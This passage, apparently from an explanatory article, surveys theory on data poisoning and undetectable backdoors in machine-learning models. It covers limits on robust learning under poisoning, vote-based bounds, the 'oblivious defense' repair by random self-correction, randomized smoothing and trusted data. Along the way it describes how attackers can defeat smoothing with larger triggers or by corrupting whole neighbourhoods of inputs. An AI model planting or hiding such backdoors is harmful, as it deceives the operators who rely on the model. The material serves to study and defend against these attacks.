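As in the argument that limits robustly-reliable learners, the poisoned data is now exactly what clean data would look like if the other label were correct. Any score computed only from that data and the input has the same value in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. This applies to neighbour counts, credibility, vote margins and any such score invented later. An operator who insists on a guarantee against 100 replacements has to give up automatic predictions for rare inputs.

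The upper bound comes from a vote much like the one in deep partition aggregation. With 0.1% of the 100,000 examples poisoned, the method splits the data into 700 parts of about 143 examples each and trains a model on each part. The adversary's 100 replacements can affect at most a seventh of the votes, so the vote is right whenever the separate models were accurate enough on clean data.

Noisy labels make the problem harder. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on some share of inputs, every deterministic learner has a distribution on which a small amount of poison raises its error to at least about twice that share. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the learner may be wrong about 10% of the time or more. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a learner that makes random choices could do better, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies that question.

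### Repairing a model without finding the backdoor

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your needing to see them. Their method comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that 62 and 162 count as the same, and it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 25 safely, a user picks a random number, say 58, and asks the program for three results:

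1. 37 + 58 = 95
2. 25 − 58 = 67 (modulo 100)
3. 95 + 67 = 62 (modulo 100)

The user never submits 37 + 25, so an error planted there has no effect. The queries submitted instead are random and usually get correct answers. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender combines the model's answers on several random inputs, each of which looks like ordinary data by itself. A backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs will rarely affect any of these random inputs. The defender needs only query access and can protect an input that the attacker chose.

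The method guarantees that the repaired output will be nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The output should also be accurate on average, but it may still be wrong for a particular input. The defender must know something about the true labels. The method can handle labels that follow linear or polynomial functions, shallow decision trees, or rules that depend on only a few features. No simple formula of this kind relates the pixels of a photograph to the label "cat". Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such repairs could work in practice.

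The assumption about the true labels also explains why the method doesn't contradict the result on obfuscated programs. In the game, the attacker chooses the original classifier and can make its labels look random. The answers on other inputs then give no information about the answer on the suspect input, so combining them doesn't help.

A simpler repair is randomized smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. It can neutralise a trigger that makes very small changes if the true labels vary smoothly and the noise is larger than those changes. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. The attacker could also corrupt the model's answers for every input near the chosen one. For example, a tax authority's fraud detector might clear a favoured person's tax return and all similar returns, so averaging over them would give the same wrong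 answer.

### Trusted data and control of training

Trusted examples can settle cases that the main training set can't. In the example with ten inputs, a clean copy of the relabelled input would show that something was wrong. But if an input makes up 0.05% of the data, a random trusted set of 1,000 examples has only a 39% chance of containing it, and a set of 5,000 has a 92% chance. The defender therefore needs the largest trusted set to cover the rare inputs that are easiest to poison.

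Trusted data is much less useful for testing a model with a signature backdoor, since the model behaves normally on every trusted example. The operator could train a new model on that data, or take more control over the original training. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the company training the model ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers it didn't choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only customers who can specify the training procedure, and many customers hire an outside company because they can't.
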